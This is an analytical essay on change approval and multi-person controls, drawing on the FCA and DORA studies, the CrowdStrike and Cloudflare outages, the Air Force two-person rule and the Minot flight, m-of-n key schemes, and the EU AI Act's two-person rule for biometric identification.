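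The firms could evidently tell in advance which changes were more dangerous, as a tiered system requires. But most incidents came from changes that were not major. The published figures imply that the 1.6% rate was calculated from about 860,000 changes, of which about 68,000 were major. Major changes therefore made up about 8% of the total and caused about 19% of the incidents. A firm that reviewed only its major changes, and did so perfectly, would still have had about four-fifths of its incidents. It might have avoided more than a fifth of the harm, though, since major changes may have caused the worst incidents.

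Failed changes tend to be serious. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that they were the root cause of 7.4% of incidents that affected customers, but 24% of incidents that firms rated as high severity.

The low rate for emergency changes is surprising, because these get the least review beforehand. The FCA suggested that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open when they make the change. In the second case, staff might record any new damage as part of the existing incident, which would make the emergency change look harmless. Many emergency fixes may also be small. The figures don't show that firms could stop reviewing other changes and get the same result. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that participants in the FCA's workshops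 still wanted experts to review emergency changes.

The FCA's most quoted finding is that change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected none in 2019. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, goes further and calls the boards "an exercise in risk theatre". Johnston wrote this for Kosli, which sells software for automating such controls.

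The approval rate alone supports neither judgment. Since only 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, even a board that could predict every incident might approve well over 90% of proposals. Suppose a board approves 95 of 100 proposals, and 3.8% of those, or between three and four, cause incidents. With that same 95% approval rate, the board could have caught 58% of the proposals that would cause incidents, if all five it rejected were among them, or about 5%, if the rejected proposals were no riskier than the rest.

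A company could test the board's judgment by having members write down, before each change, how likely it is to fail. After a year, it could check whether the changes they rated more likely to fail had failed more often than the others. If not, the board cannot usefully tell good proposals from bad ones, however many it rejects.

### DORA's surveys of software teams

DORA has studied the wider question of whether organizations that use outside approval do better or worse than others. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, it surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organizations develop and release software. It sorted them into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. The typical elite team released several times a day and had a failure rate of 0–15%. The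 typical low performer released between once a month and once every six months and had a failure rate of 46–60%.

Respondents whose organizations required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval went with a lower failure rate. (One sentence in the report, read literally, links heavy approval to fewer failures, but this is probably a slip, because it contradicts the next paragraph.) DORA suggests that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release changes in larger batches, which are riskier. It reports that its data supported this explanation. Respondents who had a clear approval process and knew its steps were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

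The finding that outside approval goes with slower delivery is the easier one to believe, since waiting for a board takes time. Slower delivery also explains part of the 2.6 figure. Two of the four measures that define a low performer are about speed, so making engineers wait could move an organization toward the bottom group even if its changes failed no more often.

The finding about failures is weaker evidence than it is usually presented as, because DORA surveyed each respondent once and did not assign organizations to use a board. Organizations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, and DORA itself observes that organizations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. Suppose 6% of changes fail at companies with fragile systems, and a board reduces this to 4%. If 4% also fail at companies with sturdier systems and no board, a survey will show no difference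 between the two groups, even though the boards prevented a third of the failures that would otherwise have occurred at the companies that have them.

DORA's measure of failure is also coarse. Its lowest band runs from 0% to 15%, which would include the FCA's rates for both all changes and major changes. If a board cut a bank's failure rate from 3.8% to 1.6%, the bank would still give DORA the same answer. The measure also counts every failure equally, so one that engineers rolled back within five minutes counts as much as one that destroyed a year of records, the kind that a heavy review is supposed to prevent.

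Finally, the respondents were not a random sample. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organizations familiar with DevOps, an approach that brings together the people who write software and those who run it. Many supporters of DevOps already dislike approval boards, which may have affected how they described their organizations. DORA did check whether industry and company size mattered. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes partly to heavy processes and partly to software whose parts depend closely on each other. These two causes are hard to separate because the same organizations tend to have both.

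Other surveys had similar results. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that change management was most effective at firms with more automation and less rigid, less manual approval. Octopus Deploy found that organizations using committees from several departments scored about 40–60% lower on delivery than those with very complex approval chains but no committee, probably because committees are hard to schedule. Puppet, CircleCI and Octopus Deploy all sell tools for automating this work, and their surveys also report correlations. These surveys make the effect on speed more credible but leave the effect on failures largely uncertain.

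### Whether approval boards are useless

*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, concludes that approval by an outside body, such as a change advisory board, is "worse than having no change approval process at all". The book draws on DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

A board can improve proposals even if it rejects none of them. A team that knows it will have to defend a plan may test it more carefully, or withdraw it, and neither shows up in the approval rate. GitLab's reviewers, for instance, tell the author what to fix before they will approve a change. If most authors make the corrections and resubmit, nearly every request will be approved, even though the review has changed many of them. This effect is plausible, but neither the FCA's approval rates nor DORA's surveys measure it. A company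 could measure it by comparing the first draft of each plan with the version it approved.

Boards also coordinate timing. The FCA suggested that they may work more like "flight control" than like inspectors. An air traffic controller is useful even though nearly every plane is allowed to take off, and the same could be true of a board that approves nearly every change. Moyle and colleagues report that the FCA's study found dependence on other projects to be the most consistent threat to a successful change, which gives this view some support. Two teams may each have a sound plan to upgrade connected systems on the same night, and only someone who sees both plans will spot the conflict. A shared calendar, which GitLab requires for its C1 and C2 changes, might do this job as well as a meeting.

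*The New Change Management*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that DORA's work does not show that organizations could do without a change process, because it compares central approval with local approval. In Forrester's own research, effective change management was associated with much better service availability, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not linked to better availability, better business results or fewer failures. Forrester therefore defends the change process but not the traditional board.

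*Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on *Accelerate*, lists four approval arrangements that the surveys compared. Teams with no approval process and teams that relied on peer review performed better, while teams that sent all changes to an outside body performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance.

That last group is the closest to a tiered system. The result suggests that limiting outside approval to risky changes avoids most of the delay, as one would expect from a tiered system, but it does not show that the remaining approvals prevented any problems. The good results of teams with no approval are also hard to interpret, because a small team with an easily restored website can skip approval more safely than a bank can.

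DORA's alternative to boards is peer review, in which another team member reads the change before it goes into the main version of the code. This can satisfy separation of duties, which rules for payment card data and US federal systems often require. The team's tools record who wrote the change and who approved it, so an auditor can check both. Automated tests then check for errors the reviewer missed. Teams can also set automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a certain amount, even if a reviewer has approved it.

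A teammate knows the code better than a board does, but may share the author's assumptions or be reluctant to hold up a friend's work. For this reason, GitLab requires a reviewer from a different team for C1 and C2 changes, the riskiest, while colleagues review low-risk ones. This seems a sensible compromise, and it avoids treating all changes the same way, which DORA lists as a common mistake.

DORA would keep the board but give it other work, such as keeping teams informed of each other's plans, helping them improve their processes, and deciding when to accept more risk in return for an earlier release. The evidence supports taking routine changes away from boards. It is much less clear whether boards should also stop reviewing the few changes that a company cannot undo, since neither the FCA nor DORA reported results for those separately.

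### When AI increases the number of changes

DORA's headline findings since 2025 are about AI. In the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 95% of the nearly 5,000 respondents had adopted AI. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, links AI to both the better performance and the greater instability in the report. DORA published another report in May 2026, and DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) concludes from it that AI worsens chaos in organizations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews.

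The greater number of changes puts pressure on peer review in particular. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify's engineers merged each month. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes software teams that report pressure on their reviews. If the number of changes doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, each change either waits longer or gets half as much attention, and approval fatigue becomes more likely.

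The average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes in 2019. At a failure rate of 1.6%, that is 560 incidents a year. If the firm made twice as many changes, it would have to halve its failure rate to 0.8% to keep the number of incidents the same. It could also accept more incidents and make each one less harmful. Spotify seems to be working on both the failure rate and the harm, since it has revised its automated testing and its capacity for rollbacks.

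## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, a routine update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centers. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that the company released 10 to 12 such updates every day. CrowdStrike handled them much as IT departments handle pre-approved standard changes.

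### Two ways to update the same program

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor which programs start and which files change. An ordinary program can usually crash without stopping the computer, but an error in the kernel can crash Windows itself.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. In the first, CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on a new version of the program, then released it in stages to its own staff, early adopters and finally everyone else. Customers could keep some or all of their computers one or two versions behind.

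The other kind of update, "Rapid Response Content", consisted of small files that listed suspicious behavior patterns for the sensor to detect. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay a version behind on the sensor itself.

### The missing 21st input

The fault began in the sensor, which had gone through the heavier checks. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests did not reveal this because every test file accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The first four files that CrowdStrike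 sent to customers, in March and April, also accepted any value for that input.

One of the patterns in the July 19 update required a specific value for the 21st input. The Content Validator was also designed for 21 inputs, so it passed the pattern. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid part of memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test from March, the Content Validator and the success of four earlier files. Four successes are weak evidence, and none of those files used the input that caused the crash. Loading the July file on a single test computer would very likely have revealed the problem, because the sensor crashed as soon as it tried to apply the new pattern.

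### Reversing the change and reversing its effect

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, which was quick for a rollback. Computers that connected after the withdrawal never received the file.

But withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed. They had saved it to disk, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many of them crashed again before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these computers in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. If that took 15 minutes per computer, repairing all 8.5 million would take more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22, according to *Testimony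 of Adam Meyers* (2024), a statement to Congress by one of the company's senior vice presidents. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29.

By then the outage had caused harm that no repair could undo. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that 3,000 flights were canceled and 11,800 delayed. Hospitals canceled surgeries, and some emergency calls did not go through. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of the hearing, *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cites the insurance company Parametrix's estimate that the incident caused $5.4 billion in losses.

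The change was a two-way door because CrowdStrike could withdraw the file within minutes, but its effect was not, because CrowdStrike delivered corrections through the sensor, the program that was crashing Windows. A reviewer would have learned more by asking whether a computer that the file had broken could still receive a correction than by asking only whether CrowdStrike could withdraw the file.

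### A tier based on the kind of file

CrowdStrike had in effect chosen the tier of checks by the kind of file rather than by the harm it could do. Both of its reports pointed out that Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code. That is accurate, but it doesn't justify lighter checks, because code in the kernel reads the data and a bad file can crash Windows just as a bad program can. An update that could disable millions of computers at once, with no reliable way to repair them remotely, belonged in a heavier tier. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* quotes Adam Meyers, who represented the company at the hearing, as saying that "we are now treating the content updates as code".

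The lighter tier probably seemed safe because it had worked for so long. Meyers wrote that the company had gone a decade without such an incident. If it sent 11 updates a day throughout that time, it sent about 40,000. Even at one failure in 40,000, a $5.4 billion loss averages $135,000 per update. A long record can be evidence that failures are rare, but it is little help in estimating how much damage the first one will do.

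### How staged release limits the loss

Several of CrowdStrike's remedies deal with this particular error. The company now checks that the number of inputs matches when it builds the sensor, and the sensor no longer reads past the end of the list. CrowdStrike also added checks to the Content Validator. These fixes should prevent the same crash, but not necessarily one caused by a different, unexpected error.

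Staged release is meant to limit the damage from unforeseen errors. CrowdStrike tests each new file, then sends it to a small group of computers and checks their reports for crashes, a jump in false alarms or slower performance. If it finds nothing wrong, it sends the file to a larger group and checks again. If it finds a problem, it rolls the file back before the remaining computers receive it. To catch a fault like the one in July, the check has to treat missing reports as a sign of trouble, because a crashed computer can't report the crash.

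If the July 2024 update had gone first to 0.1% of the computers it affected and been stopped there, it would have hit 8,500 machines instead of 8.5 million. If losses had fallen in proportion, they would have been $5.4 million instead of $5.4 billion. They might have been lower still, because a company can help 8,500 computers much more easily than millions. An extra approver who catches half of all serious errors would cut the average loss only by half. That approver would also have had to spot a missing input that several rounds of testing had not caught, whereas with a staged release somebody only has to notice that the first computers have stopped working.

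Staged release therefore protects very well against sudden crashes, but less well against harm that appears slowly. A file that corrupts records only at the end of each month could reach every customer before anyone noticed. The first group also has to resemble the others, because a group of only office laptops may not reveal a fault that affects hospital equipment. Staged release doesn't make the harm reversible for the first group, so that group should consist of machines that somebody can repair quickly, such as CrowdStrike's own.

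Swalwell reminded the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in increments, moved code out of the kernel, and built a mechanism that automatically returned a computer to a working state when it detected an error. Such a mechanism reverses the effect of a faulty update as well as the update itself, because the computer doesn't have to wait for a correction from outside. Neither CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis nor Meyers's written testimony includes one among the remedies.

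### Cloudflare's outages in 2025 and 2026

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar gap in its release process. It released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds.

On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. This doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots, and the software that routes its traffic failed when the file exceeded a built-in limit. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were making the database change gradually, but the system produced a new file every five minutes and sent it across the network. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query, so the network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Making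 the change gradually had failed to contain the damage and made the cause harder to find. Engineers restored a good file about three hours after the first errors, then needed more than two and a half hours to bring back the remaining services.

The outage on December 5 began with a fix to protect customers against a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. React's developers had given the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed. Engineers released the fix gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it, so they turned the tool off through the system that changes the whole network at once. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this exposed an error that had been in the code for years, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic went down for about 25 minutes.

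Turning off a test tool that no customer uses must have looked very safe. The engineers also followed a standard procedure that had worked before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. Service returned within about a minute once they reversed the change. Cloudflare's servers could still receive the correction, unlike the computers that CrowdStrike had crashed.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised to release configuration changes in the same way as software. Each team would define in advance what counts as a failed release, and a failure at any step would start an automatic rollback. But before this work was complete, a change intended to make the network safer caused another outage.

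That change automated the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a faulty query returned all customer-owned addresses instead of only those awaiting removal, and the new task began deleting them. By the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total. Some customers could restore their own service from Cloudflare's website, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers didn't finish restoring those until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after stopping the task. The task worked through the addresses gradually, which limited the damage, but nothing paused it automatically, so the outcome depended on how quickly a person found the cause. Cloudflare now plans an automatic cutoff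 for deletions that are unusually fast or broad.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* announcement of May 2026 reports that the company has finished the main work. A new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them in stages, monitors the network and rolls the changes back when something fails. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good version. For some services, Cloudflare updates its free customers first and the most critical parts of the network more slowly. The company expects that the faulty file from November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This seems likely for that file, since it caused errors almost immediately.

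### The cost of delaying a security update

The best argument for CrowdStrike's old process is that security updates lose value when they are delayed. Meyers told Congress that attackers are shortening the time between breaking into a system and stealing data. Cloudflare similarly said it sent out its bot-detection file quickly because attackers constantly change their methods. If CrowdStrike knows how to detect a new attack at noon but some customers don't receive the update until three o'clock, attackers have three more hours to use that attack against them.

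This argument applies less well to the changes that caused the outages. CrowdStrike's July file was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods, and Cloudflare's December change only turned off a test tool. Both could probably have waited an hour. They went out immediately because those systems sent out every change immediately, urgent or not. Cloudflare concluded that changing its whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

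An urgent update can also go through the same stages with shorter waits. The July file crashed computers so quickly that a ten-minute pause after the first group would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. By the rough figure above, faulty updates cost an average of $135,000 per release. If staging prevented nearly all of that loss, it would be worthwhile as long as the delays led to less than $135,000 in additional attack damage per update, on average, across all of CrowdStrike's customers. The damage from delaying an update could easily exceed this limit if the update protects against an attack that is already spreading, but almost certainly would not if the update only collects data.

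Customers differ in how much delay they can accept, which is a reason to give them some control over when they update. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reports that customers can now choose to be among the first to receive content updates or schedule them for later. A hospital might update its office computers early and its operating-room computers a few hours later. But if every customer chose to wait, there would be no early group to expose faults, so CrowdStrike still needs volunteers or enough varied computers of its own.

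## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, digital keys and biometric identification

Staged release works because the first group is small and the damage is repairable. It wouldn't work for nuclear weapons, since even one unauthorized detonation would be a catastrophe. The US Air Force therefore tries to prevent harmful acts, partly through a two-person rule it calls the Two-Person Concept.

### Who may work on a nuclear weapon

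The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (Air Force Instruction 91-104, 2013) set out the two-person rule. The rule was meant to stop anyone acting alone from doing anything wrong or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or certain critical parts. Each unit had to identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people had to be present during any task.

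Each member of a team needed certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear duties. Members also had to complete safety training, know the safety requirements of the task and be assigned to it. Each also had to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A cook with a security clearance could not be the second person for a missile technician, because the cook might not notice if the technician connected the wrong cable.

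Other rules prevented units from meeting the requirement only on paper. Two people with interim certification could not form a team. Guards who controlled entry to a zone could not count as the second person for someone inside it. An unqualified worker, such as an outside repairer, could enter only for a specific task and only when escorted by a full two-person team.

The US Air Force counted it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if the person touched nothing. But in a team of more than two, one member could use a toilet inside the zone if it gave no access to the weapon and the others knew where he or she was. Teams could also depart from the rule when an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or the weapon's security, though war plan exercises did not count as emergencies. The emergency exception is narrower than the emergency tier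 in many IT departments, where a failed service can justify skipping advance review.

In March 2020 the US Air Force replaced the instruction with a longer one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in April 2022. A supplement for units in Europe and Africa, also titled *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), still built on that version in March 2024. The rules on zones, teams and emergencies barely changed, but the stated aim is now to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone person to do something wrong. This is more realistic than promising that a lone person cannot do so, because two people can conspire or both stop paying attention.

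Under the newer instruction, locks can also enforce the rule. During some maintenance at a missile launch control point, one qualified person may watch a door alone if the critical parts are gone and the door has two combination locks. No team member may know both combinations.

Launch crews for the Titan II missile had a similar arrangement. The missile would not launch unless the crew turned two keys at the same time, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser, as quoted in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018). The switches were too far apart for one person to reach both, so an officer who stole a colleague's key still could not launch the missile alone.

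### Stopping a saboteur and catching a mistake

The two-person rule is meant to stop a malicious individual and to catch honest mistakes, and some of its features serve one of these aims much better than the other.

| Feature | Effect on a malicious individual | Effect on an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No-lone zones | A witness is always nearby | Small, unless the witness is checking the work |
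| Reliability screening | Keeps out some dangerous people | Keeps out some people who are unfit for the work |
| Ability to recognize an incorrect act | Makes disguised sabotage harder | The main protection |
| Separated keys and split combinations | One person cannot act at all | Small, because both people may believe the same wrong thing |
| Numbered seals on switches and covers | Reveal tampering afterwards | Reveal some accidental openings |

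The second person can stop a saboteur simply by refusing to take part or raising the alarm, but to catch a mistake they have to know the correct action and compare it with what is in front of them. Two launch officers who both believe a false order will turn both keys. Amazon's two-person code review is mainly meant to catch mistakes, although it also makes it harder for one engineer to slip in malicious code.

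The Air Force's two-person rule does not require an independent check. The two members of a team usually work from the same orders and checklist, so if the orders are wrong, both start with the same error.

### The flight from Minot in 2007

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew believed that the 12 cruise missiles on board, six on each of two pylons, had no warheads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot had decided to swap one of the pylons for another whose parts were closer to expiring. They updated the official movement plan but not the documents they used for daily work, so the handling team collected the original pylon, which still had its warheads.

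Four groups should have checked the missiles' payload before takeoff, and none did so properly:

- The crew that opened the storage shelter should have shone a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the label inside. The Defense Science Board puts the time for this check at about 45 minutes. Major General Douglas Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, found that the pylon had left the shelter after only 22 minutes. One of the drivers had not seen anyone with a flashlight.
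- The drivers should have checked the payload before connecting their trailers. One admitted that he had skipped this step because he was sure his pylon was harmless. He was right about that pylon, but the other one held the warheads.
- The crew chief at the aircraft should have checked before accepting the missiles.
- The bomber's radar navigator should have checked all 12 missiles but looked at only one, on the pylon without warheads. The navigator told Raaberg that the training had covered only a spot check.

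The controller who authorized the move could have looked up the pylon in a tracking program, which listed the warheads. He testified that nobody had trained him to do this.

A phone call almost stopped the move. While the team was at the shelters, a supervisor mentioned the pylon to the head of a maintenance shop, who told him that it had not been through her shop and was not ready. He promised to call her back. When he couldn't find the pylon on a schedule, he phoned the team, who told him that he had the wrong one. He found the pylon on another schedule and on a whiteboard, and let the move go ahead without calling her. The whiteboard was not reliable confirmation, because a colleague had copied it from notes of a meeting that used the uncorrected documents. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if the supervisor had called back.

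The move had enough people, with six positions on the handling team alone, including two drivers and a sentry. Raaberg wrote that the supervisors and schedulers "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received". The crews skipped or shortened the payload checks because they believed the missiles carried no warheads, which is what the checks were meant to verify. In effect, they had put the move in a light tier based on a label that nobody had confirmed.

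The Defense Science Board found that the checks had weakened over many years. Crews had begun to connect trailers before the first check was finished. Some crew members did not think that "verify" meant physically looking. A sheet of paper had replaced the large placards and orange cones around pylons without warheads. On the day of the move, only the unarmed pylon had paper signs, but nobody on the team noticed. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it still required this for warheads on intercontinental missiles.

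According to Raaberg, the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles but could have dropped them in an emergency to save weight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) reports that the bomber landed at Barksdale at about 11:30 a.m. and a munitions team came to unload it at about 8:30 p.m. That team followed the procedure and found the warheads. Any of the four earlier groups could have done the same, so Minot needed people to do the existing checks more than it needed additional checkers.

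The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers, which make each crew check the missile itself instead of relying on the schedule. It also recommended storing nuclear weapons separately from missiles without warheads. Separate storage seems the stronger remedy, because it would still help when everyone is tired or rushed.

### Sagan's argument about added guards

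Three years before the Minot flight, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards might make a nuclear site less secure. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He gave three reasons for the warning. A single failure, such as a guard who helps the attackers, can defeat several protections at once, which he calls common-mode error. Guards may work less carefully because they expect others to catch what they miss, which he calls social shirking. People who feel better protected may also take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

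Shirking alone can cancel the benefit of a second checker. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 80% of errors. Two inspectors who are equally careful, and whose misses are unrelated, catch 96% between them. If each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, fewer than the single inspector. They match the single inspector when each catches about 55%. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured the benefit of a second checker in hospitals.

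In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, accepts that each added guard raises the chance of having a traitor in the force. But he argues that a larger force has enough people to put two on every critical task, while a very small one may not. He adds that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. One traitor is also less likely to disable a large force than a small one.

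Suppose each guard independently has a 1% chance of being a traitor, so a site with one guard has a 1% risk. With ten guards, the chance of at least one traitor rises to 9.6%, as Sagan feared. But if a two-person rule means that an attack needs two traitors, the risk with ten guards is only about 0.4%. With 20 guards it is 1.7%, higher than with one guard, although the two traitors would still have to find each other and get assigned to the same task. Bunn is therefore right that a two-person rule can more than make up for the risk of adding guards, but the advantage shrinks as the force grows.

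Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards shirk. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion at Stanford, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had shown them how little good empirical work there was on insiders. The two later wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. This shows that guards need watching, but not that a site with fewer guards would lose less.

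Minot fits Sagan's account fairly well, since several groups relied on the same wrong schedule and on each other. Suppose four checks each miss 10% of wrong payloads. If the misses are unrelated, all four fail once in 10,000 cases. If a shared belief makes everyone skip the check in 1% of cases, all four fail about 100 times as often. A fifth check based on the same belief would barely help, but the crew at Barksdale, who served as a fifth check, caught the error because they looked for themselves.

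### When any m of n keyholders must agree

The Titan II's launch keys follow a 2-of-2 rule, in which both keyholders have to act. This protects well against one bad keyholder, but either keyholder can block the action by refusing or falling ill. A more general rule lets any m of n keyholders act. For example, a company might give each of three directors a key and require any two of the keys to open a safe.

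The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this with digital secrets in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws a line whose height at position 0 is 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the three people its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the 7, but one point is not enough because many different lines pass through it. To require three people, the line is replaced with a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic within a finite set of numbers, so that one person's point reveals nothing about the secret.

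The best-known m-of-n rule protects the internet's root domain, the top of the system that translates names such as example.org into computer addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that the address it receives is genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

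About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the working keys for the following months. Each site has seven outside volunteers, each with the key to a safe-deposit box that holds a smartcard. At least three volunteers must take part, because the device that stores the root key needs three of the seven cards to use it. ICANN's staff control the building and the safes, so the volunteers could not use the root key without the staff. Everyone follows a written script, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony. Another seven people hold pieces of the key that unlocks the backups, and any five of them can restore the root key if the devices at both sites fail.

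A simple calculation shows what such numbers achieve. Suppose that each keyholder independently has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse a key and a 10% chance of being unavailable on the day. For a 2-of-3 rule, misuse requires at least two bad keyholders:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,400.

The group cannot act if at least two keyholders are unavailable:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

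The same method gives the other rows:

| Rule | Chance that enough keyholders would misuse it | Chance of being locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 480 million | 2.6% |

For a fixed number of keyholders, raising m makes misuse less likely and a lockout more likely. Adding keyholders without raising m does the reverse. Raising both can reduce both risks, which is why 3 of 7 does better than 2 of 2 in each column, but the organization then has to vet seven people and keep track of seven keys. The choice of m should depend partly on which error is easier to undo. A high m makes sense if misuse would be permanent but a lockout would last only until somebody returns from vacation. If keyholders can lose their keys for good and nobody else can open the archive, a lockout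 is a one-way door too, and n should be well above m.

The figure of 1 in 480 million is far too optimistic for any real system. It holds only if the keyholders are compromised independently, but the same faulty software or thief could compromise all of them. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000, the risk of misuse can't fall below 1 in 1,000, whatever m is. Choosing keyholders from different countries and employers gives some protection against a common failure, but they still use the same equipment.

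ICANN had trouble with lockouts in 2020. In February, a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days. In April, the pandemic kept volunteers from traveling, so some of them sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony remotely. ICANN also signed nine months of working keys instead of the usual three so it would need fewer ceremonies. These measures avoided an interruption, but they temporarily gave ICANN more of the control that the rule was designed to spread. Anyone who sets up an m-of-n rule should decide on such exceptions before they need them.

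### Two people to confirm a biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act also sets a two-person rule, for remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone.

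Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system, and it matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the stadium may not turn the visitor away because of the match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and both must be natural persons, so a second AI system cannot replace either. The recital explaining the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. Automatic logs can be enough to document their separate checks.

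The rule is mainly meant to catch mistakes. The word "separately" suggests that each person should compare the images alone, but the article does not forbid the second person from seeing the first person's answer. Both will normally know that the system has reported a match, which may make them more likely to see one. Another part of the article warns about this tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A stadium that wanted a more independent check could mix the reported match with a few similar faces and ask each person to pick one without seeing the system's choice.

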